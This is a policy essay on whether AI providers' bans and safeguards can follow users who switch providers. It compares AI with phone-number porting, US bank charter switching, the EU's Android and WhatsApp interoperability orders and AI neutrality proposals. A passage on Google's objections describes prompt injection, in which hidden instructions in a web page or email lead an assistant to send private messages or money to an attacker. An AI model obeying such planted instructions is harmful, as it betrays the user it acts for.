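Honest customers could still move easily under these rules. An Australian changing phone companies usually has to answer one text message, and a British customer trying a new app logs in to their bank. Neither needs the old company to approve their reasons. Regulators put most of the burden on firms. The firm that receives the customer or their data has to meet legal requirements, someone has to verify the request, and a firm that fails faces consequences.

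Open banking relies on licences, but many small Australian phone companies resell capacity on a licensed operator's network. The 2020 standard covered them because it applied to every mobile company, whatever its size. A bank that is liable refunds the customer, which repairs some of the harm, while a phone company pays its penalty to the government and the victim may have to recover the lost money from their bank.

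Australia's experience suggests that how many companies check transfers matters as much as how good the checks are. The careful companies already had good checks in 2019, but those couldn't protect their customers from a transfer to a company that lacked good checks.

### How well the lesson fits AI

AI companies are in a similar position to Australian phone companies before 2020, except that far more than 3% of the market lies outside any shared rule. In both markets, the people a rule is meant to stop can choose the company with the weakest rule.

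Banks, by contrast, have a shared minimum for their most important rules against misuse. Anti-money-laundering laws require every bank to identify its customers, watch for suspicious activity and report it to the authorities. If one bank turns somebody away, the next has the same basic duties, although banks can choose their supervisor, which may affect how strictly those duties apply. Governments can also change the rules for all banks at once. In November 2026 the US Treasury's financial crime unit asked for comments on new requirements for checking customers, according to PYMNTS's *Bessent Says Proposed FinCEN Rule Cuts Bank Red Tape to Fight Crime* (2026). An AI usage policy binds only the users of the company that wrote it, and that company can relax it on its own.

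A common minimum safety standard for AI, binding every provider a user could move to, would first require agreement on what to forbid. Agreement was easy for phone numbers, since nobody defends stealing them. It should also be possible to agree on banning fraud, child sexual abuse material and help with biological weapons. Agreement on political campaigning or erotic fiction is much less likely, and there may be no safety reason to seek it.

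The safeguards also protect different people, which is a harder difference to resolve. The checks on phone transfers protect a customer from a thief, so the customer wants them to work and complains when they fail. An AI ban often protects other people from the customer. If OpenAI bans a fraudster who then signs up for Gemini under their own name, an identity check will confirm their identity but won't reveal the ban, and the fraudster won't complain to a regulator that Google accepted them.

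Payment fraud shows the same limit. Authentication works well when a criminal impersonates the customer, but badly when the real customer approves the payment. It is even less useful against first-party fraud, in which customers cheat the bank, for example by disputing a payment they knowingly made. Banks told Delesalle and Davey that first-party fraud was rising. To catch it, a bank has to monitor how customers use their accounts, as AI providers monitor for misuse.

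Authentication can help with some AI risks. A thief who broke into a ChatGPT account could export months of private conversations, so a company should verify the account holder before it releases an archive, much as a phone company does before it moves a number. Better checks on logins and API keys would also reduce the supply of stolen access to resellers. Age checks protect the user, as bank security does, but the comparison is less exact because a teenager may try to get around them, while a phone owner would welcome a check before their number is moved.

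Liability rules are harder to apply to AI than licensing or authentication rules. When a phone number is stolen, there is a victim, a sum of money and a record of the company that accepted the transfer. A person who loses money to a phishing email can rarely tell whether an AI model wrote it, let alone which one. Britain's system of splitting refunds between two payment firms works because both firms appear in the payment record. An equivalent rule for AI providers would depend on stored prompts, which many business customers pay providers not to keep. If a user switches to an open-weight model on their own computer, there is no new provider to license or fine.

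## What happened when banks could choose their regulator?

American banks can choose which public agency supervises them, and they can switch later. Some have switched to get weaker rules or gentler enforcement, a form of regulatory arbitrage. Each switch leaves an official record, so researchers know far more about banks that change supervisors than about people who change AI providers.

### How a bank changes its supervisor

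A bank needs a charter, the licence that lets it operate, from either the federal government or a state. A bank with a national charter answers to the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC). A state-chartered bank answers to its state's banking department and to a federal agency, which is the Federal Reserve if the bank has joined the Federal Reserve System and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it hasn't. Until 2011 the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) supervised thrifts, which are savings institutions that concentrate on mortgages.

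To switch charters, a bank applies to the agency it wants to join. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) explains that the bank doesn't need its current chartering agency's permission, though the new agency should turn away an unsafe bank. *Switching primary federal regulators* (Rosen, 2005) puts the usual wait at 15 to 30 days and counts 2,298 changes of federal supervisor between 1977 and 2003. About one bank in nine switched at least once. A third of the switches followed mergers, often because two banks with different supervisors had to settle on one.

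Supervisors have a financial reason to keep their banks. The OCC gets almost all of its budget from fees that national banks pay, and most state banking departments charge fees too. When Chase Manhattan chose a state charter after a merger in 1995, the OCC lost 2% of its budget. When the bank's successor returned to a national charter in 2004, New York's banking department lost 27% of its revenue. In the 1970s, Federal Reserve chairman Arthur Burns feared that agencies would relax their standards to attract banks, which he called a "competition for laxity".

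### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

Countrywide Financial, one of the largest American mortgage lenders, announced in November 2006 that it would give up its national bank charter and move $88.9 billion of assets to a thrift charter. The OTS would replace both the OCC, which supervised its bank, and the Federal Reserve, which supervised the parent company. Countrywide said it wanted a single supervisor that focused on housing.

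Outsiders suggested another reason. Six weeks earlier, the federal agencies had issued joint guidelines on riskier types of mortgage, and American Banker's *Countrywide to Drop Bank Charter in Favor of OTS* (2006) reported that many expected the OTS to apply them less strictly than the other agencies. One thrift executive called the OTS "a little more relaxed". The OTS also had reason to welcome Countrywide, because Citigroup had decided that year to move $174 billion of assets out of thrift charters.

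The OTS approved the switch, and Countrywide's bank began operating as a thrift on March 12, 2007, according to National Mortgage News' *Countrywide Thrift Conversion OK'd*. The following year Countrywide had to sell itself to avoid failure. By November 2008 the government had seized three of the largest institutions the OTS regulated, including Washington Mutual, the biggest American bank ever to fail. *Regulator failed to rein in banks' risky practices* (2008) reported that the OTS had let its thrifts' reserves against losses fall to a historic low.

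Countrywide's case is better evidence of why a bank might switch than of what switching does, because the company had made many of its risky loans before it moved. According to the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official American inquiry into the crisis, examiners carried out a confidential study of six large lenders while Countrywide was still under the Federal Reserve, and found a rapid increase in very risky loans. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies responded with non-binding guidance, which the OTS opposed and helped delay for almost a year. A lax agency could therefore weaken enforcement at banks it didn't supervise. Susan Bies, a Federal Reserve governor at the time, also recalled a worry that stricter rules would put the Federal Reserve's own banks at a disadvantage against lenders it didn't regulate.

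The Commission concluded that letting firms pick their supervisors had become "a race to the weakest supervisor". But it also found that regulators had ample power in many areas and chose not to use it. The Cato Institute's *Don't Blame Competition Between Regulators* objects that Britain had only one bank supervisor and Northern Rock still failed. This shows that a banking crisis can happen without competition between supervisors, though it could still have made the American crisis worse.

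Congress abolished the OTS through the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, and the OCC took over supervision of its federal thrifts. The OCC would therefore still supervise a bank that made Countrywide's move today.

### The same bank under two examiners

Comparing strict and lenient supervisors can mislead, because risky banks may choose lenient supervisors. Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues (2013), in *Inconsistent Regulators*, avoided this problem by using a rotation, introduced by federal law in the 1990s, in which state and federal examiners take turns inspecting the same state-chartered bank, usually every 12 or 18 months. The timetable doesn't depend on the bank's condition, so if one set of examiners regularly gives worse marks, the difference comes from the examiners.

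Each inspection ends in a rating from 1, for a bank that raises no concern, to 5, for one that needs immediate attention. American Banker's *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* describes the sample as examinations between 1996 and 2010 of state banks with less than $10 billion in assets and ratings of 3 or better. Federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often as state examiners did, although both applied the same rules. State examiners then partly reversed this by upgrading banks more often. The gap was widest in the rating for management, where examiners have the most discretion.

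The difference affected how banks behaved. Under federal examiners, banks reported more bad loans, held more capital and earned lower returns. Agarwal and colleagues also found that states with more lenient examiners had more bank failures. This finding is weaker evidence than the results from the rotation, because a struggling local economy can cause both leniency and bank failures. State examiners were more lenient when local unemployment was high, and when they had less money and fewer skilled staff. The researchers found no sign that examiners went easy on banks in the hope of being hired by them.

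Banks also seemed to notice the difference, since a state's leniency helped predict which banks would enter it or relocate there.

### Most switches look harmless

Bank managers give ordinary reasons for changing supervisors. Chase Manhattan switched its Delaware bank in 1990 to sell insurance, and HSBC's American bank changed its charter in 2004 to expand more easily across the country. Others want lower fees. *Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) found evidence that switching also lets banks escape examiners who want a "quiet life" and so resist any change that would make their work harder.

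The 2005 study tested whether banks switched regulators to take more risk. Rosen excluded switches that followed mergers and compared the remaining switchers with similar banks that had never switched. From the year before a switch to five years after it, switchers' return on assets rose by 0.091 percentage points, or about a tenth of their average return. Their capital, which absorbs losses, fell by 0.463 percentage points as a share of assets, or about a twentieth of the average.

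Banks that switched regulators didn't fail more often than expected. Based on their condition when they switched, 1.82% were expected to fail within five years, and 1.46% did, a difference small enough to be chance. Rosen concluded that competition between supervisors had helped banks without increasing risk.

That conclusion rests mainly on switches after 1991, because earlier ones had little effect on returns. But few banks of any kind failed in the good years that followed. About 1,000 switches took place between 1992 and 2001, and the failure rate among them was 0.17%, so the test depended on one or two failed banks and could hardly have detected a moderate increase in risk. The data also end before the 2008 crisis, when hidden risks would have been most likely to show.

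An earlier, less favourable study by Rosen found that banks that switched regulators between 1980 and 1993 performed worse than similar banks that didn't, according to American Banker's *Research Scan*. Rosen suggested at the time that some managers were trying to hide bad news from examiners who knew them well.

### Better ratings after a switch

Rezende studied a more immediate reward for switching, a better inspection rating, using inspections of small and medium-sized banks from 1993 to 2012. A rating of 3 or worse brings more inspections and often higher fees, so a bank has reason to want a 2. Among national banks with a 3, about a third of those that kept their charters received a better rating at the next inspection, compared with about two thirds of those that moved to a state charter. Among state banks with a 3, about a third of those that kept their charters improved, compared with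 about half of those that switched.

These figures alone don't show that new supervisors were generous, because agencies are supposed to accept only sound banks. So Rezende used the agencies' fees to separate the effect of switching from the condition of the banks that switched. Fees rise unevenly with a bank's size and differ between agencies, so switching is cheaper for some banks for reasons unrelated to their safety. In this analysis, the chance of a rating of 3 or worse fell to almost zero for banks that switched, from 12% for national banks and 14% for state banks.

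The near-zero estimates probably overstate the falls. They barely changed when Rezende used different fees in the calculation, which suggests that they depend a good deal on the assumptions of the statistical model. A simpler analysis showed falls from 12% to 5% and from 13% to 4%, but it did less to account for differences between the banks.

Banks' ratings improved whichever way they switched, so one agency being more lenient than the others can't explain the pattern. The new regulators may have favoured incoming banks to win their fees, or taken time to find their problems. Silverton Bank is an example of how such a delay can happen. It moved to the OCC in August 2007 with a rating of 2, even though OCC examiners had already seen significant weaknesses. The OCC didn't complete a full inspection until June 2008, when it downgraded Silverton to a 5, and the bank failed in 2009.

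Colonial Bank's switch looks more like an attempt to escape its regulator. The OCC had rated the bank 2 in 2007 but was pursuing a downgrade when Colonial moved to a state charter in 2008. The OCC believed its findings had prompted the move. Colonial failed in 2009.

Rezende also compared banks with the same ratings. About 0.27% of those that hadn't switched in the previous four years failed in a given year, compared with an estimated 0.74% of recent switchers. This suggests that a good rating was less reliable when the bank had recently changed supervisors, though it doesn't mean that switching made banks fail.

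Rosen and Rezende may both be right if most banks switch for ordinary reasons and a minority switch to escape an examiner who has found something wrong. Switching would then look harmless on average, but that average would be a poor guide to the banks a supervisor most needs to stop.

### Moving money to countries with weaker rules

Banks can also send money abroad to escape a strict regulator without changing their charter. Houston, Lin and Ma (2012), in *Regulatory Arbitrage and International Bank Flows*, compared countries' banking rules with the flow of bank funds between them and found strong evidence that banks had transferred funds to markets with fewer regulations. The link was much stronger when the receiving country was developed and had strong protections for property and creditors.

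Weak rules were therefore only part of what attracted banks to a country. A bank that lends abroad also needs courts that will make borrowers repay.

### The limit on switching under an enforcement order

Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act stops a bank from escaping a penalty by switching between a state charter and a national bank or federal thrift charter. A bank may not switch while it is subject to a formal enforcement order, such as a cease-and-desist order, from its current federal agency or state supervisor, or to a memorandum of understanding with either, if the order or memorandum concerns a "significant supervisory matter". A state-chartered bank also may not switch to a federal charter while it is subject to a final enforcement action by a state attorney general.

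The law allows an exception if all of these conditions hold:

1. The federal agency that would take over the bank sends written notice of the move to the agency or state supervisor behind the order or memorandum. The notice includes a plan to deal with the problem in a way consistent with the bank's safe and sound operation.
2. The agency or supervisor that receives the notice doesn't object to the move or the plan within 30 days.
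3. The new federal agency carries out the plan after the move.
4. If a state attorney general has taken a final enforcement action, approval of the move depends on the bank's compliance with it.

The Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC's *Interagency Statement on Section 612 of the Dodd-Frank Act* (2012) says that exceptions should be rare. A bank might qualify if it had already largely fixed the problem or had new owners or managers. If the bank does switch, its new regulator keeps the old ratings and any unfinished corrective measures in place.

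A bank that wants to switch must also send its application to both its current and its prospective federal agency. If the current agency is running an investigation that will probably lead to an order soon, it must tell the new agency and give it access to the case files. Colonial left while a downgrade was pending. A pending downgrade isn't an order, so the ban might not have stopped the move, but Colonial's agency would have had to share information if an order had been likely to follow.

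At least one thrift has disputed what the rule covers. In 2012 it argued that its written agreement with the OTS didn't count because it was only a "supervisory tool". The OCC replied that the agreement was clearly enforceable.

Most proposed moves fall outside the Section 612 ban. According to the Richmond Fed, most banks that have switched since the crisis are small ones moving from national to state charters, often because state supervisors are closer and easier to reach.

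### How far the comparison with AI holds

A bank that changes supervisors remains subject to broadly similar rules, and both supervisors are public bodies. An AI provider sets its own rules, so a user who changes providers may escape the rule as well as its enforcer. The bank studies therefore probably understate how much switching AI providers can change.

The rotation study applies well to AI. If public examiners with identical instructions can differ in strictness by a factor of almost two, two AI companies with the same written ban on fraud may differ by more. The tests described earlier used a similar method, giving different AI models the same requests, and also found wide gaps. A common minimum standard for AI would therefore need someone to check that providers apply it equally. Agarwal and colleagues' explanation for leniency suggests looking at small AI companies, which may have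 too few skilled staff to monitor their users well.

The threat of losing fees puts similar pressure on AI providers only when it comes from large customers, such as the Pentagon, or from large groups of users who dislike the same restriction. New York's banking department lost more than a quarter of its revenue when one bank left, while a chatbot company with ten million subscribers paying the same price loses a ten-millionth of its subscription revenue when one cancels.

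Being new to a supervisor is probably a bigger advantage in AI than in banking. Silverton's new supervisor inspected the bank before accepting it and still took months to give it the right rating. An AI provider usually accepts a new user within minutes and learns nothing about their previous account.

Rosen's results offer some support for not restricting ordinary switching, because people also change AI providers for price, quality or convenience. But the bank failure rates have no measurable equivalent for AI, because failed banks appear in public records and nobody can count the harmful requests that succeeded after a user changed providers.

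Section 612 works because a bank has one charter at a time and can't lawfully operate without one. By the time the bank tries to switch, one public agency has already issued an order or signed a formal agreement with it, and another has to approve the new charter. The main obstacle to applying a similar limit on switching to AI accounts is that no public body records users' violations or approves new accounts. Users can also use several providers at once or turn to an open-weight model.

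## Can a company refuse access on safety grounds under interoperability rules?

Interoperability rules can require a large technology company to open its phones or messaging service to competitors. Under the EU's rules, the company can keep out an AI assistant that would make its devices insecure. It probably can't keep one out just because the assistant's maker allows uses that the company would forbid. The main test is an order the European Commission gave Google on July 16, 2026.

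### What Google must open on Android

The order applies Article 6(7) of the Digital Markets Act (DMA), under which a gatekeeper must give competitors free and effective use of the operating-system features that its own services use. According to the European Commission's press release *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026), 60% of EU users have an Android phone. On those phones, Gemini can do things that rival assistants mostly can't, such as starting on a spoken command or operating other apps.

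The European Commission's Q&A *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open. Google may restrict five of them to assistants that pass a check.

| Purpose | Features | What a rival assistant could do |
|---|---|---|
| Starting the assistant | Long press on the home button; wake words | Open by button or voice, even with the screen off |
| Understanding the situation | Data that apps store on the phone\*; context-aware suggestions\*; live input from the microphone, camera and screen | Show a flight number from an email when a friend asks about it |
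| Acting for the user | Tasks inside apps\*; screen automation\*; system settings\* | Send a message, order a meal, turn off Bluetooth |
| Using the phone's resources | Google's on-device models; the rival's own on-device models; running in the background | Summarise text without sending it to a server |

Google is not allowed to require that a rival assistant be the phone's default before giving it access, so people can keep several assistants on one phone. If Gemini refused a casual rule-breaker's request, that person could call another assistant by its wake word.

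Google must make the changes in Android 18, and by August 1, 2027 at the latest, according to the Commission's questions and answers. It has until August 1, 2028 for one function, which lets several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. TechCentral.ie's *EU forces Google to open up Android and its search engine* says instead that Google must have fully implemented the Android rules from July 2027, while the Commission's press release says that users will start to benefit then.

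### Google's objections and the Commission's safeguards

Google's main worry is what a badly protected assistant could do with this much access. *Balancing Interoperability and Security in the Age of AI* (Kleidermacher and Liderman, 2026) describes prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email and the assistant follows them as if they came from its user. A chatbot tricked this way may give a wrong answer, but an assistant that can read the screen and operate other apps might send the user's private messages or money to the attacker. Kleidermacher and Liderman both work on Android security at Google, and twelve outside security specialists signed their call for more expert consultation.

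The Commission addresses this with a certification scheme for the five restricted features. Google may set privacy, security and integrity conditions if they are objective and apply equally to everyone, but it may not add commercial conditions. Google must publish draft terms by February 1, 2027 and final terms by May 1. From then on, Google or an independent certifier must decide each application within four weeks. Users also choose which assistants to install and what each may access.

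Kleidermacher and Liderman find three gaps in the scheme. It doesn't cover live input from the microphone, camera and screen, which they say Google must make available to any app. Users must be able to bypass the scheme and give an uncertified app powers such as screen automation. Independent certifiers could also approve an assistant without Google's oversight.

The second objection seems the strongest, because scammers are good at talking people into granting permissions. A consent check does little when the real user has been deceived, as in the fake-refund scam in open banking. The first is weaker because the Commission holds rivals to the same conditions of consent and awareness as Google, which should rule out secret recording by an app that follows the rules. The third is hard to reconcile with *Keeping the Gate* (2026), Wolters Kluwer's legal analysis of the decision, which reports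 that Google approves the certifiers, can revoke a certification, and appoints the body that hears appeals.

Google Ireland and Alphabet, Google's parent company, asked the EU's General Court on September 28, 2026 to annul the order in full or in part (Case T-639/26), according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Google argues that the order would weaken privacy safeguards and create security risks, according to Telecompaper's *Google appeals EU orders on AI access and search data*. Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026) reported that Google also says Android is already open to other services. Filing such a case doesn't automatically suspend an EU decision, so the deadlines stand unless the court orders otherwise.

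### Insecure software and lax rules

The DMA has a narrow exception for safety. Article 6(7) lets a gatekeeper take "strictly necessary and proportionate measures" so that opening a feature doesn't "compromise the integrity of the operating system, virtual assistant, hardware or software features" it provides. The gatekeeper must have "duly justified" those measures.

Suppose two companies apply for certification. The first company's assistant forwards the user's emails to a stranger when a web page contains a hidden instruction to do so. The second company's assistant resists such attacks but writes abusive messages that Gemini would refuse to write. Google could refuse the first because it puts the phone and its data at risk. That reason would not apply to the second, because its messages harm the people who receive them but don't stop the phone from working properly.

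The certification conditions that Wolters Kluwer quotes fit this reading. An assistant must be "adequately hardened against key agentic risks", meaning the risks of software that acts by itself, and its maker must keep up with newly found weaknesses and monitor how well the assistant withstands them. These conditions cover attacks on the assistant but not which requests it will refuse.

The Commission took an even narrower view of the exception in 2025, when it ordered Apple to open iPhone features to other companies' devices. It held that legislators had considered cybersecurity and data protection as justifications but chose integrity alone, and that a gatekeeper can't exclude others because it doesn't trust them, since nobody else can verify whether it trusts them. Wolters Kluwer sees a contradiction with the Android decision, which lets Google examine a developer's reliability. It suggests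 the most likely explanation is that the Commission considers AI agents riskier than headphones and watches. If so, the Commission has already widened the exception once for AI, though only to cover more kinds of security risk.

Google has more room to suspend a certified assistant, which it may do temporarily if it has consistent evidence that the assistant has been engaging in practices that can cause immediate harm to users. Google might argue that an assistant that encourages a suicidal teenager meets this test. An assistant that helps its user defraud other people is a harder case, because the victims may never have used it. Even a justified suspension would cover only the five restricted features, so people could still open the assistant and talk to it.

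Two of the unrestricted features affect safety enforcement more directly. Google must give rival services equal access to the AI models it already installs on Android phones and shares with other apps, including Gemini Nano. Rivals may also install their own models and share them with other apps. Any refusals built into Gemini Nano would still apply in a rival's app, but a rival might install a model whose refusals had been removed. Models that run on phones are small, so missing refusals matter more for abusive messages than for cyberattacks.

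There is a good reason not to let Google judge other companies' usage policies, because it sells its own assistant and could decide which lawful uses every assistant on most European phones may support. But without that check, users could open a secure assistant with very weak rules on fraud or weapons using the same button as Gemini. The Commission points out that the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act still apply, but those laws cover personal data and product security, not what a chatbot helps people do.

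### The chatbots that Meta removed from WhatsApp

On October 15, 2025, Meta changed WhatsApp's terms for businesses. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the new terms restricted AI providers when AI was the main service they offered. Companies like OpenAI could no longer offer their chatbots on WhatsApp, so Meta AI was the only general-purpose assistant left there.

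The Commission opened an investigation in December under ordinary competition law, which forbids dominant companies from abusing their position. On March 4, 2026, Meta let rival chatbots back into WhatsApp for a fee. *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (Chan, 2026) reports that the Commission provisionally considered the fee equivalent to the ban, and that its competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called the fee "not economically sustainable for competitors".

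On June 9 the Commission ordered Meta to restore the old terms within five working days. The order lasts until the investigation ends, or until June 2029 at the latest. Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. The Commission can issue such temporary orders when competition could suffer serious and irreparable damage before its final decision. Italy's competition authority had acted earlier.

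Meta called the order "regulatory overreach" and said it would appeal. It objected that some of the world's largest companies would get a product for free that European businesses pay for. It had also argued that technical pressures justified keeping the chatbots out. MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* reports that the Commission rejected this argument in the full decision, published in October.

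Meta's defence was therefore about capacity and cost, so the case doesn't settle whether a safety defence would succeed. But Meta's rule would have been hard to defend on either ground, because it excluded a whole type of business, however any particular chatbot behaved, and let Meta's own assistant stay. A rule that banned all chatbots, including Meta AI, from undressing people in photographs would be much easier to defend. The order restores the old terms, including whatever they said about spam and abuse, so it doesn't appear to stop Meta from removing a chatbot that breaks those terms.

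### When a model provider cuts off a customer

The DMA order and the WhatsApp case concern the platforms through which people reach an assistant. A model provider can also refuse to supply the model itself. Anthropic has done so at least twice, which competitors and developers disliked.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026), a proposal from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator in the United States, examines the first case. Windsurf made a coding tool that relied on Claude by default. In May 2025, the press reported that OpenAI had agreed to buy the company. Less than a month later, Anthropic gave Windsurf five days' notice that it would lose direct access to some Claude models, and some frustrated users moved to competitors. A spokesperson said that Anthropic was giving priority to lasting partnerships, and Anthropic's Jared Kaplan said more directly that "it would be odd for us to be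 selling Claude to OpenAI". OpenAI never completed the purchase, and Windsurf later offered Claude again.

The second case is harder to judge. In January 2026, Anthropic blocked other companies' tools and rivals from using Claude without authorisation, according to VentureBeat. The tools let people use a personal, fixed-price monthly Claude subscription inside another company's coding program. Heavy users can pay far more through Anthropic's API, which charges for each request.

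Anthropic could give a safety reason for such a block, since misuse is harder to spot in an account's activity when an unknown program sends the requests. It also had an obvious commercial reason, because subscribers who had to give up another company's tool might switch to Claude Code, Anthropic's own tool. The blocked tools could still use the API at the usual price, so they lost only cheaper access to Claude, which makes the block less severe than what happened to Windsurf.

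Ramzanali and Rajan object most to another part of the January crackdown, in which Anthropic curtailed its rival xAI's use of Claude through the coding tool Cursor. They consider it an abuse of a gatekeeper's power for Anthropic to block its customer's customer. But Anthropic needs the same power to stop a fraudster who uses Claude through another company's app, so a law that removed that power to protect competitors would also protect the fraudster.

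### A duty to treat similar customers equally

Ramzanali and Rajan want American law to require neutrality from companies that sell access to their models. Their draft bill would forbid "unjust or unreasonable discrimination" between similarly situated customers in price, speed, reliability, access and model versions. A provider would have to treat its own products, and companies it has invested in, like any other customer. For example, OpenAI's start-up fund has invested in Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers. Under the bill, OpenAI could not give Harvey better service than Harvey's competitors. The bill would also ban fees for switching models or using several at once.

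The market they describe is concentrated. By one estimate they cite, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google received 88% of what businesses spent on model APIs in 2025. An app maker that loses access to one of the three has few equally good alternatives.

Ramzanali and Rajan clearly intend the proposal to allow bans. They accept that a provider may refuse terrorists and criminal groups or slow down a spammer, and they call for exceptions for unlawful activity, misuse that creates fraud or security risks, and AI work by hostile states. Even without these exceptions, refusing a person caught writing phishing emails isn't the kind of discrimination the bill forbids, because that person isn't in the same situation as an honest customer.

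The draft doesn't quite achieve this, however. Its exceptions list things that the bill doesn't require a provider to do. The first is to give access to companies under the control of a foreign adversary, which makes sense. The last is to "protect against malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal activity". Read literally, that excuses a provider from fighting fraud, when the purpose was surely to let it refuse fraudsters. The drafters could fix this by saying that nothing in the bill prevents a provider from acting in good faith against such activity. Without that change, a banned customer could argue that the exception doesn't permit the ban.

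Usage policies also forbid many lawful things, such as erotic fiction and political campaigning, which the exception for fraud and illegality wouldn't cover. A rule against them would probably survive if it treated every customer alike. Special terms, such as the exemptions OpenAI grants chosen partners, would be harder to defend, because under the bill a partner's competitor that was refused access could ask why it didn't get the same terms.

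OpenAI's Daybreak programme, which vets users before giving them access, should be lawful if its conditions are public and everyone who meets them gets in, because a security researcher who has passed the identity check is in a different situation from one who hasn't. A provider that let a few companies of its choosing try a dangerous new model first would find this harder to justify, since the bill covers the availability of model versions. It could justify its choice by the companies' security or experience, but not by the fact that it owns shares in them.

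No legislature has adopted the bill, and the draft does not specify who would enforce it. If any banned user could sue to enforce it, a small provider might find it more expensive to defend a correct ban than to let the user stay.

### How to tell a safety reason from a pretext

A company that refuses access to its competitors may often do so both for safety and to limit competition. Safety is the more respectable reason, so the company has a motive to cite it even when limiting competition mattered more. Outsiders can rarely tell which reason mattered more. The company also knows its own systems better than any regulator does, so an exaggerated risk is hard to disprove.

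Apple and the Commission give very different accounts of why Apple withheld its new Siri AI from the EU. Apple said that the DMA would force it to give any AI system "nearly unlimited access to a user's device", and that regulators had rejected all its proposals, including a go-between called a Trusted System Agent that would let other assistants use the same functions safely. According to the Commission, as reported by MacRumors (2026), Apple failed to develop a solution that met EU privacy and security standards and asked for a blanket exemption instead. Both accounts could be partly true. Apple also objected on privacy and security grounds to the draft rules for Android, a competitor's system. Those objections may have been sincere, but Apple also had an interest in a precedent that would limit what regulators could ask of the iPhone.

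Because motives are hard to prove, European regulators mostly ask whether the refusal would be justified whatever the motive. Article 6(7) requires the gatekeeper to justify its measures. A measure must be strictly necessary, so it fails if something milder would protect users equally well. If a permission screen and a limit on payments would deal with the danger, Google can't ban the assistant. The measure must also be proportionate, so the harm it prevents has to be large enough to warrant the restriction. The Android decision adds that conditions must be objective and apply to everyone, with a deadline for each decision.

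The most revealing check is often whether a company holds its own product to the standard it applies to rivals. In an invented example, Google tests assistants with hidden instructions and refuses access to one that obeys them in 3% of trials. If Gemini obeys in 1% and Google applies a 2% limit to everyone, the refusal looks sound, even if Google is glad to exclude a competitor. If Gemini obeys in 4% and keeps its access, the limit can't really be about safety.

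A company can apply the same rules to everyone and still use safety as a pretext for excluding rivals. It can write a test that its own product was built to pass, or ask for years of security records that no new company has. Wolters Kluwer notes that the five restricted features are almost exactly the ones a rival most needs, and that conditions such as "advanced reasoning capabilities" are hard for a regulator to measure. Independent certifiers help because a rival can then be certified by someone other than its competitor. Google's concern that certifiers could be too lenient also has some basis, since New York's garages became more lenient when they competed for drivers who wanted to pass inspection.

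Regulators can also make the opposite mistake of dismissing a real danger as an excuse for refusing access. If an unsafe assistant is given access, it can harm its users, who may not find out until their messages or money are gone. This supports letting a company suspend access quickly on good evidence and argue about it afterwards, provided that the suspension is temporary and someone independent reviews it soon.

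### Which rules conflict with enforcement

The European order on Android opens phones to rival assistants, and the one on WhatsApp opens the messaging service to them. Each provider still decides what its own model refuses and whose accounts it closes. None of the European orders requires Google to let a banned user back into Gemini, or OpenAI to keep one on ChatGPT. The orders can weaken enforcement only indirectly, by making a laxer assistant easier to reach.

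Laws on moving user data don't restore access either. Bans on switching fees and exclusive deals don't affect refusals or filters. Rules against a provider favouring its own apps affect them only if the provider exempted those apps from its safety rules.

A law conflicts directly with a provider's safety enforcement when it makes the provider supply its model to somebody the provider wants to refuse. A neutrality rule with well-drafted exceptions would mostly require the provider to apply its safety rules consistently and give reasons. A duty to supply the model for every lawful purpose, similar to the terms the Pentagon demanded from Anthropic, would override every part of a usage policy that is stricter than the law.

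## Can bans and protections follow a user across providers?

When people change AI providers, the new company usually doesn't know about any ban or protection the old one applied. Governments and companies could partly fix this without making switching harder. They could bind every provider to the same minimum rules, help providers warn each other, check who uses the most dangerous capabilities, or let people choose to carry a protection with them.

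### Laws that set minimum standards

If every provider had to block the same request, a user would gain nothing by switching to another provider. In the earlier formula, a common minimum standard raises c, the share of requests that the next provider blocks. Several laws now apply to many AI providers, but most deal with catastrophes or users' own safety.

| Law | Who has the main duties | Misuse by users that it addresses |
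|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, rules on systemic risk | Providers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, or that the European Commission designates | Very large harms, such as help with weapons or major cyberattacks |
| California's SB 53 | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and earn over $500 million a year | Catastrophes only |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Catastrophes only |
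| Companion-chatbot laws in 12 states | Companies offering chatbots that hold continuing, humanlike conversations | Little, though some cover threats of violence |
| EU Digital Services Act, strictest tier | Online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Society-wide risks, including those to public security |

The EU AI Act comes closest to a shared standard on misuse. Its duties for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have applied since August 2025. Every provider must document its model, and a provider whose model poses a systemic risk must also test it, reduce the risk and report serious incidents. An official code of practice gives examples of suitable safeguards, such as filters, training the model to refuse, and limiting access to vetted users. But signing the code is voluntary, and signatories define their own levels of risk.

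SB 53, in force since January 2026, also leaves much to the company. A large developer must publish a safety framework, comply with it, and explain any important change. This makes it harder to weaken a rule quietly under pressure from competitors. But a company can comply by following a lax framework. In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), METR, which tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, compared the safety policies of 12 companies. All 12 included measures against misuse of a released model, but only nine set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and the dangers those thresholds covered varied.

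SB 53 defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage. A scam that empties a few hundred bank accounts falls far below that threshold. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and will require similar frameworks and reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

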